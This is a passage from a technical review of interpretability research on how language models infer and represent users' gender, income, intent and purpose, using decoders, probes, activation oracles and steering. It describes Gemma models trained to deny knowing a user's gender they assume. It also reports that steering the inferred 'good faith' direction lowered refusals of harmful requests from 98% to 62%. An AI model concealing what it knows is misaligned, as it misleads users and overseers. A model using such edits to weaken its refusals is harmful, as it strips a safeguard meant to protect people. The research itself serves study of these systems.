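An accuracy of 61% is still modest for a question with two common answers. The 70B decoder's accuracy was only 47%, which is no better than chance if nearly all the participants were men or women. It still beat asking the 70B model directly, which was right 26% of the time with an open question and 6% with multiple choice. Guessing between "male" and "female" would score well above 6%, so the model may have avoided both answers by choosing "non-binary", though accuracy alone can't confirm this. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking directly may become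 less reliable as models become more capable.

The 8B decoder also predicted revealed beliefs better than a linear probe trained on the participants' reported genders. This illustrates the danger of using true attributes as labels, but the comparison is uneven. The probe read only the five tokens that introduce the assistant's reply, while the decoder read the user's entire last message. However, only the probe had trained on PRISM conversations.

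### Steering through the decoder

To change the user model, Choi and colleagues ran the decoder in reverse. Suppose the activations come from a Swiss user's message and the target is Lebanon. GPT-5.1 writes ten questions with answers that would be right for a Lebanese user, such as "What country does the assistant think the user lives in?" The experimenter then keeps the decoder fixed and adjusts the activations *h* to make those answers more probable:

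h ← h + η ∇ₕ log p(answer | question, h)

The gradient, ∇ₕ, shows how a small change in each activation value would affect the log-probability of the desired answer, so following it makes that answer more likely. The researchers took 20 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the size of each change. They then put the edited activations back into the subject model and had it generate a reply. This procedure computes a new edit for each conversation, whereas a steering vector adds the same direction to all of them.

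The effect of steering depended on which layers the decoder read. One version read layer 15, near the middle of the 8B model, and received those activations at its own first layer. The other read every layer and received each activation at the matching layer. Neither version was clearly better at reading the activations. But steering through the version that read every layer changed the subject model's revealed belief for most pairs of source and target, while steering through the layer-15 version had much less effect. In both cases the decoder's own answer switched to the target.

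The researchers tried several other ways of building the decoder for the 8B model:

| Decoder | Reading user attributes | Steering the subject model |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer, trained on SynthSys | Good | Good for most attribute pairs |
| Layer 15 only, trained on SynthSys | About as good | Poor |
| Keys and values at every layer, trained on SynthSys | About as good | Poor |
| Every layer, trained on Pan and colleagues' data | Nearly perfect on SelfDescribe, slightly worse on SynthSys | Worse than with SynthSys |
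| Every layer, trained on unfiltered SynthSys | Similar or worse | Almost the same as with filtering |

The decoder trained on Pan and colleagues' data read attributes almost perfectly on SelfDescribe, which the steering tests used, but it steered worse than one trained on SynthSys. Filtering improved reading but made almost no difference to steering. Choi and colleagues do not explain this.

The edit at layer 15 may have failed because it comes too late. While the model writes its reply, it accesses the user's message through *keys* and *values*, which each layer computes from the activations at every token. An edit at layer 15 leaves the keys and values from earlier layers unchanged, so the reply can still draw on the original information that the user is Swiss. A decoder that reads every layer can change the keys and values at all layers.

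That explanation can't be complete, however, because the decoder for keys and values also failed. The reply depends on the user's message only through those keys and values, so editing them at every layer could in principle have any effect that editing the residual stream could. Steps of the same size may have been too weak there. Following the gradient may also produce changes that alter the decoder's answer without altering anything the subject model uses. Similarly, changes to an image's pixels that are too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon.

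The decoder learns to answer questions correctly about activations from normal conversations, but its training doesn't reward it for producing edits that work. Belief self-distillation, by contrast, trains one representation for both reading and writing. The probes behind the Harvard dashboard showed a milder gap between reading and steering, since the probes that read attributes best weren't the best for steering. The gap can be much larger with a decoder, because there are many more ways to change the answer of a neural network with billions of weights.

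The researchers also measured the edits' success narrowly. For gender, they started the infobox for the model and measured the probability that it would fill in the target gender. For country, occupation and religion, they let the model write freely and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the result. Both methods show that the edits changed how the model described the user when asked, which is good evidence that its estimate of the user changed. Neither shows whether the model would also recommend different clothes or give different financial advice.

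Choi and colleagues also measured whether the decoder's answer matched the model's revealed belief throughout the 20 updates. The decoder that read every layer did well on this for gender and worse for the other attributes. Its answer tended to switch almost immediately, while the model's behaviour changed gradually, so for part of the process the answer indicated a change that hadn't fully happened. The agreement score is also imperfect. It multiplies the two sets of probabilities and averages over the steps, so it is below its maximum even when the decoder and the model agree exactly but are both uncertain.

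### Edits the decoder had no part in

Steering a model through a decoder and then asking the same decoder what changed is somewhat circular. A fairer test is to edit the model by an independent method and check whether the decoder's answers reflect the edit.

Choi and colleagues did this with *circuit tracing*, a method for finding the individual units, or neurons, that contribute most to a particular output. They traced which neurons led the 8B model to fill in a given country in the infobox, then picked the most influential ones by hand: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. While the model read a description of a user from another country, they set these neurons to between 10% and 90% of an extreme value that occurs about once in ten million tokens of ordinary web text.

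Pushing the France neurons harder made the model more likely to write "France" in the infobox and the decoder more likely to answer that the model represented the user as French. The two probabilities rose together fairly closely. The decoder also tracked the model well for many other pairs of countries, though it had never been trained on edits of this kind.

The decoder that read only layer 15 tracked these edits as well as the one that read every layer, so its trouble with steering didn't come from failing to detect changes in the user model. Edits that changed the model's behaviour also changed layer 15, and the decoder reported those changes. But when the experimenter searched for an edit that would change the decoder's answer, the search found one that changed little else.

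These experiments don't settle whether the neurons represent the *user's* country. The researchers chose them for their effect on the first token of the country's name, so some might simply promote the word "France" or French topics in general. The decoder could then answer "France" because it detected the word. A harder test would compare a message in which the user asks for help with a letter to a French colleague with one in which the user mentions living in Lyon. Neurons that represent the user's own country should respond differently to the two messages, and so should the decoder.

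### Showing what the answer is based on

A decoder gives its answer without showing which parts of the activations led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, addressed this by placing a bottleneck between the subject model and the decoder. An *encoder* first converts each activation *a* into a short list of active concepts:

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc a + b)

The encoder scores the activation along each of the 32,768 directions in W_enc, as a linear probe would. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb turns the remaining scores back into a vector for the decoder. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the concepts it selects can't depend on the question.

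The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text. The encoder read the subject model's activations for 16 tokens, and the decoder had to predict the next 16 tokens. This required no labels, because the text contains the right answer. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on 78 of the SynthSys attributes, holding out gender and age.

On the two held-out attributes, the decoder matched an ordinary LatentQA decoder when the first stage used at least 36 million tokens of text, and did worse with less. With enough text, a few active concepts per token conveyed a user's gender or age about as well as the full activations did. The decoder did poorly with an encoder trained separately by a standard method for finding concepts, so training the encoder and decoder together mattered.

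The active concepts also show what information the decoder can use. In one example, the system prompt gives the user's gender as female and the user asks about brain fog. The active concepts include one for words like "her", "girl" and "she". In another, the system prompt contains hints that the user is male, and the user asks about hormonal imbalances. Two active concepts are described as "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'", although neither name appears in the conversation.

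A language model wrote these descriptions from passages that strongly activate each concept, so "Jeff" may be too narrow a label for something like "male names". Even so, the examples suggest that the model represents a male user partly with the same directions it uses for men mentioned in a text. The gender probe in the emoji study showed a similar overlap.

Like the method that steered poorly in the earlier study, this encoder reads only one middle layer. Huang and colleagues suggest that future versions read several layers, since Choi and colleagues found that this improved steering.

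### General-purpose oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to answer questions about activations in general, not just about users. Their training data had about a million examples, combining Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts, yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task in which the decoder predicts the words before or after a given activation.

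One of their tests used versions of Gemma 2 9B that another group had trained to treat every user as a man, or every user as a woman, while denying that they knew the user's gender. When the user asks, "What gender do you have on file for me?", the model does not reveal it. The oracle named the right gender 97% of the time from the activations for that exchange, and 99.5% of the time from those for the last ten tokens alone.

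This is much better than the 61% on PRISM, but the task is easier. The subject model was trained on many examples to make the same assumption about every user, so it doesn't have to infer anything from the conversation. The oracle had also been trained on questions about whether a text describes a man. Still, a decoder trained only on Pan and colleagues' data, without those questions, reached 91% with the best learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights), but only 65% with the next best. Results with the full mixture were much less sensitive to the learning rate.

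One clear advantage of the test over PRISM and SelfDescribe is that a decoder can't get the answer from the user's words, because every user asks the same question and it contains no cue to the answer. A decoder that merely reconstructed the text from the activations and drew its own conclusions from it would have to guess.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a harder test of this kind by training subject models on the biographies of 100 fictional people. They then gave each model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for that person's favourite food, sport or country of origin. The oracles for three open models averaged about 14% accuracy, compared with about 5% for untrained decoders, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The subject models answered open questions about these people correctly over 80% of the time, so the oracles missed most of what the models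 could recall. This may be partly because the models retrieve those facts only when needed, and so might not represent them while processing the name.

Oracles also answer when they have little evidence. Karvonen and colleagues warn that theirs often guess because they were not trained to express uncertainty. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), four oracles answered 17% to 65% of the samples correctly, depending on the oracle and the task. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists false and vague answers among the main problems, and attributes part of the difficulty to Pan and colleagues' training questions, which ask about details of a prompt rather than the model's own reasoning. Replacing that part of the training data raised the score on a broad set of tests from 0.24 to 0.31, where chance is zero. *Natural language autoencoders* learn, without set questions,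 to describe an activation well enough for another model to reconstruct it.

### Whose inference is it?

A correct answer may also come from the decoder's reasoning rather than the subject model's. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the oracles, gives the example of a model that represents several details about a user but has never combined them to conclude that the user is Irish. A decoder trained to predict demographics might combine them itself and then report the conclusion as the model's.

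A linear probe is less prone to this because it only measures activations along one direction. A decoder, as a full language model, could recover "kimchi stew" from the activations and infer the user's attributes itself. The paired Rolls-Royce sentences would be less informative for decoders than for probes, because a decoder that had recovered the whole sentence could tell a car's owner from the owner's friend even if the subject model had not.

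The decoder's 73% agreement with revealed beliefs is weaker evidence against this worry than it seems, because the decoder began as a copy of the subject model. If it recovered the conversation and guessed the user's gender itself, it would tend to repeat the subject model's mistakes rather than land closer to the truth. Its guesses would then match the model's beliefs even if it had not read those beliefs. Agreement would be more informative if the decoder had started from a different model, because the two would be less likely to share errors.

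The circuit edits are stronger evidence because the user's message stays the same throughout. If the decoder only reconstructed the text of a message about kimchi stew, it would keep answering "South Korea" however strongly the experimenter steered the France neurons. But its answer changed with the model's behaviour, so the decoder must have been responding to more in the activations than a record of what the user wrote.

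## A compact user representation trained for both reading and writing

Choi and colleagues trained their decoders only to read activations, and edits made through them often changed the decoder's answer more than the model's behaviour. *Belief self-distillation* trains one representation for both reading and editing. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), Holmov, Huang and colleagues compress a model's representation of its user into 128 numbers. They train the compression so that a second copy of the model, given only those numbers, answers questions about the user as the first copy would if given the whole conversation.

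### How the training works

Suppose a user discussing a holiday hints at a tight budget. To find out what the model infers about the user's income, the researchers follow the conversation with a multiple-choice question with the options low, middle and high, and record the probability the model gives each letter. They repeat this at least four times, varying the wording and rotating the options to reduce the influence of a preference for the letter A, and average the probabilities. The paper calls this average the model's *belief* b about the user's income. This method doesn't require labelling the conversation or knowing the user's actual income.

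The training uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student, whose own weights never change. The teacher processes the conversation. A *read map*, the matrix A, then converts the teacher's activation at one layer and the last token into a much shorter list, the *user vector*:

v = A h_teacher

In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduces 4,096 numbers to 128. The student gets the question about income but not the conversation. A *write map*, the matrix B, turns the user vector back into 4,096 numbers and adds them to the student's activation at the same layer:

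h′ = h_student + B v

The student now answers the question, with probabilities b̂. Training adjusts A and B to minimise the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

KL(b ‖ b̂) = Σ b(value) × log [b(value) / b̂(value)]

The divergence is zero when the student's probabilities match the belief's, and large when the student assigns a low probability to an option that is likely under the belief. Suppose the belief is 0.7 for low income, 0.2 for middle and 0.1 for high. A student that assigns one third to each option has a divergence of 0.30, using natural logarithms. A student that assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.09.

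Because the student never sees the conversation, anything it gets right about this particular user must have come through the 128 numbers. These numbers have to carry information about 13 attributes. Five are social or demographic (gender, continent, education, political orientation and income), and the other eight concern the user's state of mind and dealings with the chatbot, such as trust in AI, emotional state and whether the user is acting in good faith.

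The two maps have about a million trainable parameters, compared with the model's 8 billion. The researchers trained them on 50,000 texts from a pool of about 58,000. The pool contained about 27,000 texts from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations, and 31,000 adversarial prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The researchers added the adversarial prompts because ordinary users rarely seem hostile or malicious.

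### Changing the answer about income

To make the model infer a low income where it had inferred a middle one, Holmov and colleagues average the user vectors of the training conversations for each of the two beliefs. They subtract the middle-income average from the low-income one, scale the difference to length 1 and write it into the model with strength α:

h′ = h + αBΔv

In the paper's illustration, the user asks for travel recommendations, and the edit shifts them towards more affordable options. The prompt stays the same.

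The researchers tested such edits on 86 pairs of attribute values, with 50 items per pair, and counted how often the model's answers to the multiple-choice questions flipped. They compared the edits with random directions and with ordinary steering, which uses the difference between the average full activations. All the edits had the same length at a given strength. The table also shows F1 scores for linear probes that read the model's beliefs from the full activation and from the user vector. F1 combines how many members of a class a probe finds with how often it is right when it names that class, and a perfect score is 1. Probes trained on random vectors scored 0.32.

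| Model | F1, full activation | F1, user vector | Flips, user vector | Flips, ordinary steering | Flips, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Compression therefore makes reading only slightly worse, and on Llama it comes with a much stronger edit. The advantage on Qwen looks smaller, but flip rates are hard to compare between models because they depend on how strong each model's original belief was. The average probability shift was about the same on both, at 31 percentage points on Llama and 34 on Qwen.

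These are large edits, with the strengths tried on Llama going up to 1.9 times the average length of the activation. The researchers tried several strengths and reported the one that flipped the most answers, provided the model still chose a letter for at least 85% of the items.

Ordinary steering may also do better than 21% elsewhere. It was a weak baseline on OLMo, where it had no significant advantage over the best of three random directions in a stricter test. Neplenbroek and colleagues got large effects from ordinary steering, but they steered ten layers at once instead of one. The single-layer comparison is still fair in one respect, because Holmov and colleagues chose the layer by how well they could read and steer the full activations there, before they trained any maps.

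### Where the extra strength comes from

The two kinds of steering are more closely related than they look. Because A is linear, the difference between two average user vectors is just A times the difference between the average activations. Before scaling, the two edits are:

ordinary steering: h̄_low − h̄_middle

self-distillation: BA(h̄_low − h̄_middle)

Both start from the same contrast between users, so everything self-distillation gains comes from the learned matrix BA, which redirects that contrast. The redirection itself matters, since replacing B with a random matrix of the same kind weakened the edit for 85 of the 86 pairs on Llama, 71 on OLMo and 62 on Qwen.

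Redirecting might help because A and B work at different points. A reads the end of a conversation, while B learns to write into activations for a question about the user. The model may represent income differently at these two points, in which case B translates between them. Results from the Harvard group's probes had also suggested that the best direction for reading an attribute need not be the best for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The direction that best detected truthfulness had only 21% to 64% as much steering effect as the difference of averages, with side effects on unrelated text held equal.

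But training could also produce a write map that changes the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that an edit can activate a dormant pathway, one that ordinarily has no influence on the output, and so make a model behave as if some feature had changed. For example, suppose an activation has two entries, and low- and middle-income users differ only in the first. If the later layers respond strongly to the second entry when choosing between the letters, training could lead A to read the first entry and B to write to the second. The edit would then flip many answers even though the second entry never distinguishes real users by income.

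Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied how much of a trained edit's effect comes from its training. They copied parts of an activation from one run of a model into another and compared the effect with that of copying the whole activation, which involves no training and transfers what the network itself computes at that point. In one small model, copying a single trained direction moved the verdict on film reviews three times as far as copying the whole activation. This can only happen if copying the rest of the activation would have moved the verdict in the opposite direction. When they trained the edit to match the effect of copying the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. They conclude that a larger learned effect alone is not stronger evidence.

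Their numbers come from copying, not steering, so they don't show how much of Llama's 78% is excess. Self-distillation also has a safeguard that some other methods lack, because its loss penalises a student for being more certain than the belief it imitates. But the training target is the model's answer given the full conversation, where information about the user can reach the answer through many tokens and layers. B has to produce the same answer through one layer, so it may learn to push harder there than the model ever does. The equivalent check would be to copy the full activation at that layer from a low-income conversation into a middle-income one. If far fewer than 78% of the answers flipped, much of the edit's power would come from its training.

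### When other attributes change too

The edits on Llama also changed answers about attributes they weren't aimed at. On average, an edit flipped its target attribute 78% of the time and each of the other 12 attributes 37% of the time, so an edit to income, for example, would typically change four or five other answers as well.

This makes the travel example harder to interpret. If the model recommends cheaper hotels after the edit, it may be responding to the user's income. But the same edit may also have made it infer that the user left education after school, is stressed, or lives on another continent, any of which could change its travel advice.

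Some leakage may be reasonable. People with little money are less likely to have been to university, so a model that learns a user is poor should perhaps revise its estimate of the user's education. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about sentiment and toxicity, which may be hard to separate because toxic text is usually negative. To judge how much of the 37% is reasonable, an experimenter could compare the edit's effect with that of a natural hint. If a remark about being short of money changes the inferred education in 10% of conversations and the edit changes it in 40%, most of the leakage isn't a reasonable revision.

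Leakage can also arise because directions overlap, as those for age and wealth did in the toy example. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, steered a model towards several values at once and derived a correction for overlapping directions. Suppose the unit directions for income and education have an inner product of 0.5. A push of 1 along income then also moves the activation by 0.5 along education. The correction collects the inner products in a matrix G and multiplies the desired changes by its inverse:

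G = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1], and G⁻¹ (1, 0) ≈ (1.33, −0.67)

Pushing the activation 1.33 along income and −0.67 along education moves it by exactly 1 along income and 0 along education. In an experiment on climate questions, this correction raised the net effect from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points. The net effect is the effect on the target value minus the average effect on the other values.

The correction guarantees a clean edit, but later layers can still mix the attributes. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models and found significant side effects in 33% to 50% of pairs, while steering along random directions changed almost nothing. Similarity between the directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the answers disclose more uncertainty, but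 steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Overlap alone can't explain this difference, because the overlap between two directions is the same whichever one is used for steering.

Four of the 13 user attributes, including good faith and trust in AI, have nearly the same direction. Even if editing one of them always flipped the other three, that would be only three of the 12 unedited attributes, or 25%, and it would not explain the effects of editing any of the other nine. Leakage must therefore extend beyond this cluster.

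### Probes trained on stated cues

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on users' self-descriptions can detect what a model infers from ordinary conversation. They wrote four statements for each attribute value and put them before everyday requests. For example, a user with low income says "I don't have much money" and then asks why people must file tax returns. They trained one set of probes on about 15,000 such messages and another on the natural corpus, using the model's own multiple-choice answers as labels. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three models. The chance score is 0.34.

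| Probes trained on | Tested on stated cues | Tested on the natural corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| The natural corpus | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

A probe can thus be nearly perfect when users state their attributes but barely better than chance when the model must infer them. The researchers conclude that synthetic cues can produce different representations from those formed in natural conversation.

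The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, however, because the test messages contained new requests but the same four statements for each value as the training messages. A probe could score 0.99 by recognising "I don't have much money" without learning anything general about poor users. The Harvard group's synthetic conversations have a similar weakness. The fall to about 0.4 may therefore result from training on only four statements per value, rather than from a difference in how the model represents stated and inferred incomes.

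The second row of the table supports this reading. Probes trained on the natural corpus did much better than chance on stated cues, which they couldn't do if the two kinds of representation had nothing in common. The probes trained on stated cues also retained some information about the natural corpus, where their area under the ROC curve was 0.65 or 0.66 (chance is 0.5). This measure depends only on how a probe ranks the examples, so part of the low F1 may come from a misplaced boundary between classes.

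Probes trained on synthetic data sometimes transfer well. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on others, using both generated and real examples. On the real examples, the area under the curve was 0.87 for detecting high-stakes situations but only 0.59 for detecting whether a reply followed the user's instructions. For a concept like instruction-following, the training data has to include every kind of conversation in which the probe will be used. User attributes may need the same coverage, since people reveal a low income, for example, in many ways that share few words.

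The result matters most for studies that use probes to count how often a model infers something. It would predict the problem Neplenbroek and colleagues had with some of their age probes, which were trained on introductions and classified almost everyone as a child later in the conversation. Their steering results are less affected, because the edits changed the answers regardless of what the probes could detect.

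Studies that measure only answers have a related problem. Weeber and colleagues found nine sets of group differences with human-written conversations, and other cues, such as a name or a stated identity, exactly reproduced only two of them. The researchers suggest that a model may treat a stated identity as a sign that the user wants a personalised answer. An experiment with synthetic users who say they are poor may therefore overestimate how much a model adapts to users who only seem poor.

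### The default user

Most user vectors are similar, with an average cosine similarity to the overall mean of between 0.89 and 0.92 in the three models, so only about a fifth of a typical vector's squared length is specific to the user (1 − 0.9² ≈ 0.19). To find each model's default user, Holmov and colleagues applied the probes to the mean vector. In all three models, the probes predicted a man from Europe with a middle income, no political leaning, a neutral mood and good intentions, but only the prediction of good intentions had high confidence (0.98).

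This default reflects each model's representation of the average text in the corpus, which may differ from the model's default when it has no information about the user. Europe is a plausible result for WildChat, because among the nine places that Zhao and colleagues list, Russia, the UK, Germany and France account for 26% of users, and the US and Canada for 23%. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that WildChat's users are anonymous and unlikely to be representative, so nobody can check the other attributes this way. They used a free service that required no account, which may have attracted people from countries where ChatGPT is banned, as well as people testing its limits.

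*LUCid* (2026) tested for a default more directly by giving models no information about the user's location. The models mostly answered location-dependent questions as if the user were in the US or elsewhere in the West, and seldom acknowledged that the location was unknown. A Western default therefore appears even without WildChat, but the choice of Europe over North America may be due to that corpus.

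### Moving user vectors between models

The three models come from different developers, but their user vectors vary in similar ways. Holmov and colleagues compared them using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which subtracts each model's average vector and then checks whether conversations with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in another. A score of 1 means the patterns match perfectly. The three pairs of models scored between 0.73 and 0.79, compared with 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the conversations.

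Some of this agreement could come from the mixture of texts. Over half of the corpus is adversarial prompts, which differ greatly from ordinary chats. Two models that only separated these two kinds of text would already have fairly similar patterns, and shuffling would destroy that similarity too. Repeating the comparison on WildChat alone would show how much the models agree about ordinary users.

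The researchers then tried to transfer individual beliefs. They computed the average user vector for each attribute value in both models and found the rotation R, along with an overall scale, that best aligned the two sets of averages C₁ and C₂:

R = the rotation that minimises ‖C₁R − C₂‖²

They applied R, which may include a reflection as well as a rotation, to cases where the two models' inferences about the user differed. If Qwen inferred a low income and Llama a middle one, for example, they rotated Qwen's user vector and applied Llama's probe to it. The probe's output matched the source model's inference in 53% to 54% of cases, compared with 30% for a random rotation. That is about a third of the way from the random result to perfect transfer.

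"Transfer" here means that the second model's probe reads the vector correctly. The experiment didn't test whether writing the rotated vectors into the second model changes its answers as intended, and steering this way would probably work less well. Sadeghi and Becker moved probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between three models, one of them Llama-3.1-8B. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance above chance, while the steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect. In 11 of 12 cases, the steering vector kept a smaller share than the corresponding probe.

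### Training and testing on the same questions

Holmov and colleagues trained the write map to change answers to multiple-choice questions, then measured success mainly by whether it changed answers to the same kind of question. Ordinary steering had no such training. The gap between 78% and 21% therefore overstates the method's advantage in changing the travel advice the model gives.

The paper gives some evidence that the edits reach further, with examples in which they change the protagonist of a story or the film a model recommends, and in which edits to inferred intent affect whether it refuses harmful requests. But it reports no success rate for these examples and no price measurements for the travel illustration. Long answers are also easier to damage than single letters. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) tested steering on written summaries and found that text quality fell at higher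 strengths, sharply for toxicity. A model that can still answer multiple-choice questions after a very large edit might therefore be unable to write a coherent holiday plan.

The beliefs depend partly on how the researchers ask about them. Before any edit, answers to different versions of a question matched the most common answer only 72% to 78% of the time on average. The experiments also cover only linear maps at one layer in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models might spread their representation of the user over many layers.

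The user vector is also limited to what the 13 questions cover. They don't cover the user's age or whether the family has children, though children probably matter more to a holiday than political orientation does. Training encourages the maps to preserve this information only where it helps to answer one of the 13 questions. The user vector might therefore contain no information about a toddler even when the model plans the whole trip around one.

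## Inferred intentions: good faith, meaning and belief

A question about how burglars open a particular lock could come from a worried homeowner or a burglar. The right answer depends on who is asking, which a chatbot usually has to infer. Inferences about what users want and believe are harder to study than inferences about their age or income, because a person's purpose shows mainly in the request itself. An edit to a model's internal representations that appears to change how it represents the user may only have changed how it represents the request.

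### Good faith and refusal

The user vectors in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* include an estimate of whether the user is acting in good faith. In Llama-3.1-8B, this estimate predicts with 88% accuracy whether the model will refuse a request. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.94, so a randomly chosen refused request has a 94% chance of ranking as more ill-intentioned than a randomly chosen answered one.

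Any model that refuses dangerous requests would show some correlation of this kind. A dangerous request is both a reason to refuse and evidence that the user means harm, so refusals would correlate with the model's estimate of the user's intentions even if the model never used that estimate. Editing the estimate while keeping the request the same gives better evidence that the estimate affects refusals. Moving the estimate from bad faith towards good faith lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 62%.

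Editing the user's inferred gender lowered the rate too, to 87%, as did random edits of the same size. About 11 of the 36 points therefore look like the effect of disturbing the model at all, and the other 25 depend on the direction of the edit. This split is rough because the random figure averages only three directions. The model still refused most harmful requests after the edit, so its view of the user is at most one factor in whether it refuses.

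Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had similarly found in *Who's asking?* that a model's answers to harmful queries depend on its representation of the user, and that some kinds of user lead to more charitable interpretations of such queries. A more charitable interpretation would still be an effect of how the model represents the user. But the direction could also represent how harmful a text is, in which case the edit would make the request seem milder regardless of who sent it. One way to check would be to ask the edited model how much damage the requested information could do in the wrong hands. If the edit changed only the model's representation of the user, that answer should stay the same.

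### Malice, or just a bad impression?

Even if the direction does represent the user, it may not represent intent specifically. Four directions in the user vectors nearly coincide, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.91. They run from bad faith to good faith, from distrust of AI to trust, from low to high tolerance of its errors, and from a hostile manner to a conversational one. The researchers treat the intent direction as a proxy for the whole cluster. So the model may refuse less after steering because it represents the user as well-meaning, or because it represents them as friendly or trusting. It may also represent only a general judgement of whether the user is likely to cause trouble.

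Someone who distrusts AI and checks everything it writes isn't malicious, and neither is someone who is rude while asking for a soup recipe. If a single judgement governs refusal, sceptical people would probably be refused more often than trusting people who ask the same borderline question. The study didn't test this.

However, the four directions could coincide even if the model represents the four traits separately, because each direction is a difference between averages over many texts. Suppose a model stores malice and distrust in two separate entries of an activation. Half of the users are malicious, and 82% of the malicious users are distrustful, compared with 18% of the others. The average activations of malicious and harmless users then differ by (1, 0.64), and those of distrustful and trusting users differ by (0.64, 1). These two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.91.

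The texts behind the real directions could well have this character, since over half of them were adversarial prompts. The wording of the questions may also contribute, because some versions of the question about intent offered "abusive" as the alternative to good faith, and that word describes a rude user at least as well as a cunning one. The model's answers about intent were stable, agreeing across different wordings 92% to 95% of the time, but finding out whether they reflect intent or rudeness would require testing polite users with harmful purposes and insulting users with harmless ones.

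### What a message is for

Most misjudged intentions are much less dramatic. Someone who shows a friend their first birdhouse may want congratulations, not feedback on the joinery. The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a speaker's words say from what the speaker means by them. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) tested whether language models represent what the speaker means and act on it.

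Kwon wrote pairs of messages in which a user presents one of 60 things they have made. The messages in a pair have different openings but end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one opening, the user says they rarely share their work but are proud of this piece. In the other, they ask for blunt criticism. Each opening has eight phrasings. Kwon trained a linear probe on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on the eighth. The probe reads the activation just before the model begins its reply.

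This avoids the main weakness of the conversations behind the Harvard dashboard, whose vocabulary revealed the user's attributes. On unseen phrasings, a classifier that used only the words was right 48% of the time, which is chance. The probe on Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, was right 74% of the time at layer 6 and 100% of the time at layer 24. Probes were also perfect on five other models, for a total of six models from four families. They reached 99% on the base versions of two of them, so these models evidently learn to represent the user's purpose before they are trained as assistants.

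However, counting words is a weak baseline here. If "flaws" never appeared in the classifier's training data, the classifier can't link the word to criticism. A classifier built on the meanings of whole sentences would be a harder test, and might do very well, since the openings make what the user wants almost explicit.

Kwon therefore wrote a second set in which the user never states their purpose. "It's a birthday present for my mom" suggests that the maker wants appreciation, while "it's going in my portfolio" suggests that they want scrutiny. Probes recovered the intended purpose 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% from the words alone. Because birthday presents are also a warmer subject than portfolios, Kwon trained probes on warm messages of both kinds and tested them on neutral ones. Accuracy was 83% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% on Llama-3.1-8B, where chance is 50%. Much of Llama's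 apparent inference about purpose may therefore have depended on the particular contexts. Kwon also relied on personal judgement to decide which answers were right, and someone giving their mother a birdhouse might be glad to hear about a loose nail.

### How often the models act on it

Kwon counts a reply as honouring a wish for recognition if it offers no feedback. Kwon classified replies automatically using a list of typical phrases, and the results agreed with the majority of three human raters, including Kwon, on 88% of a sample. The table shows how often each model honoured the wish, by default and when steered towards recognition. Replies were limited to 40 tokens.

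| Model | Default | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The first three models often give feedback that the user didn't want, although a probe can read the user's wish perfectly from their activations. The other three rarely give unwanted feedback. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Mistral-7B and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini did better than Qwen2.5-14B. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which Kwon tested without steering, followed the user's wish 78% of the time.

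Kwon describes the first three models as discarding the intent, which is too strong. They offered feedback to 35–43% of the users who wanted recognition and to 68–80% of those who wanted criticism. The user's purpose clearly affects what these models do, but not enough to stop them from offering feedback to people who would rather not have it.

### Steering towards recognition

Kwon first tried to close the gap by adding the difference between the average activations for the two purposes at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, where the probe was perfect, but this didn't produce the intended change. Using the probe's weights as the direction at layer 30 worked. Kwon changed both the kind of direction and the layer, so it isn't clear which mattered. The successful edit was also large, as long at full strength as the average activation at that layer. At half that strength, the model honoured 82% of the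 wishes instead of 98%.

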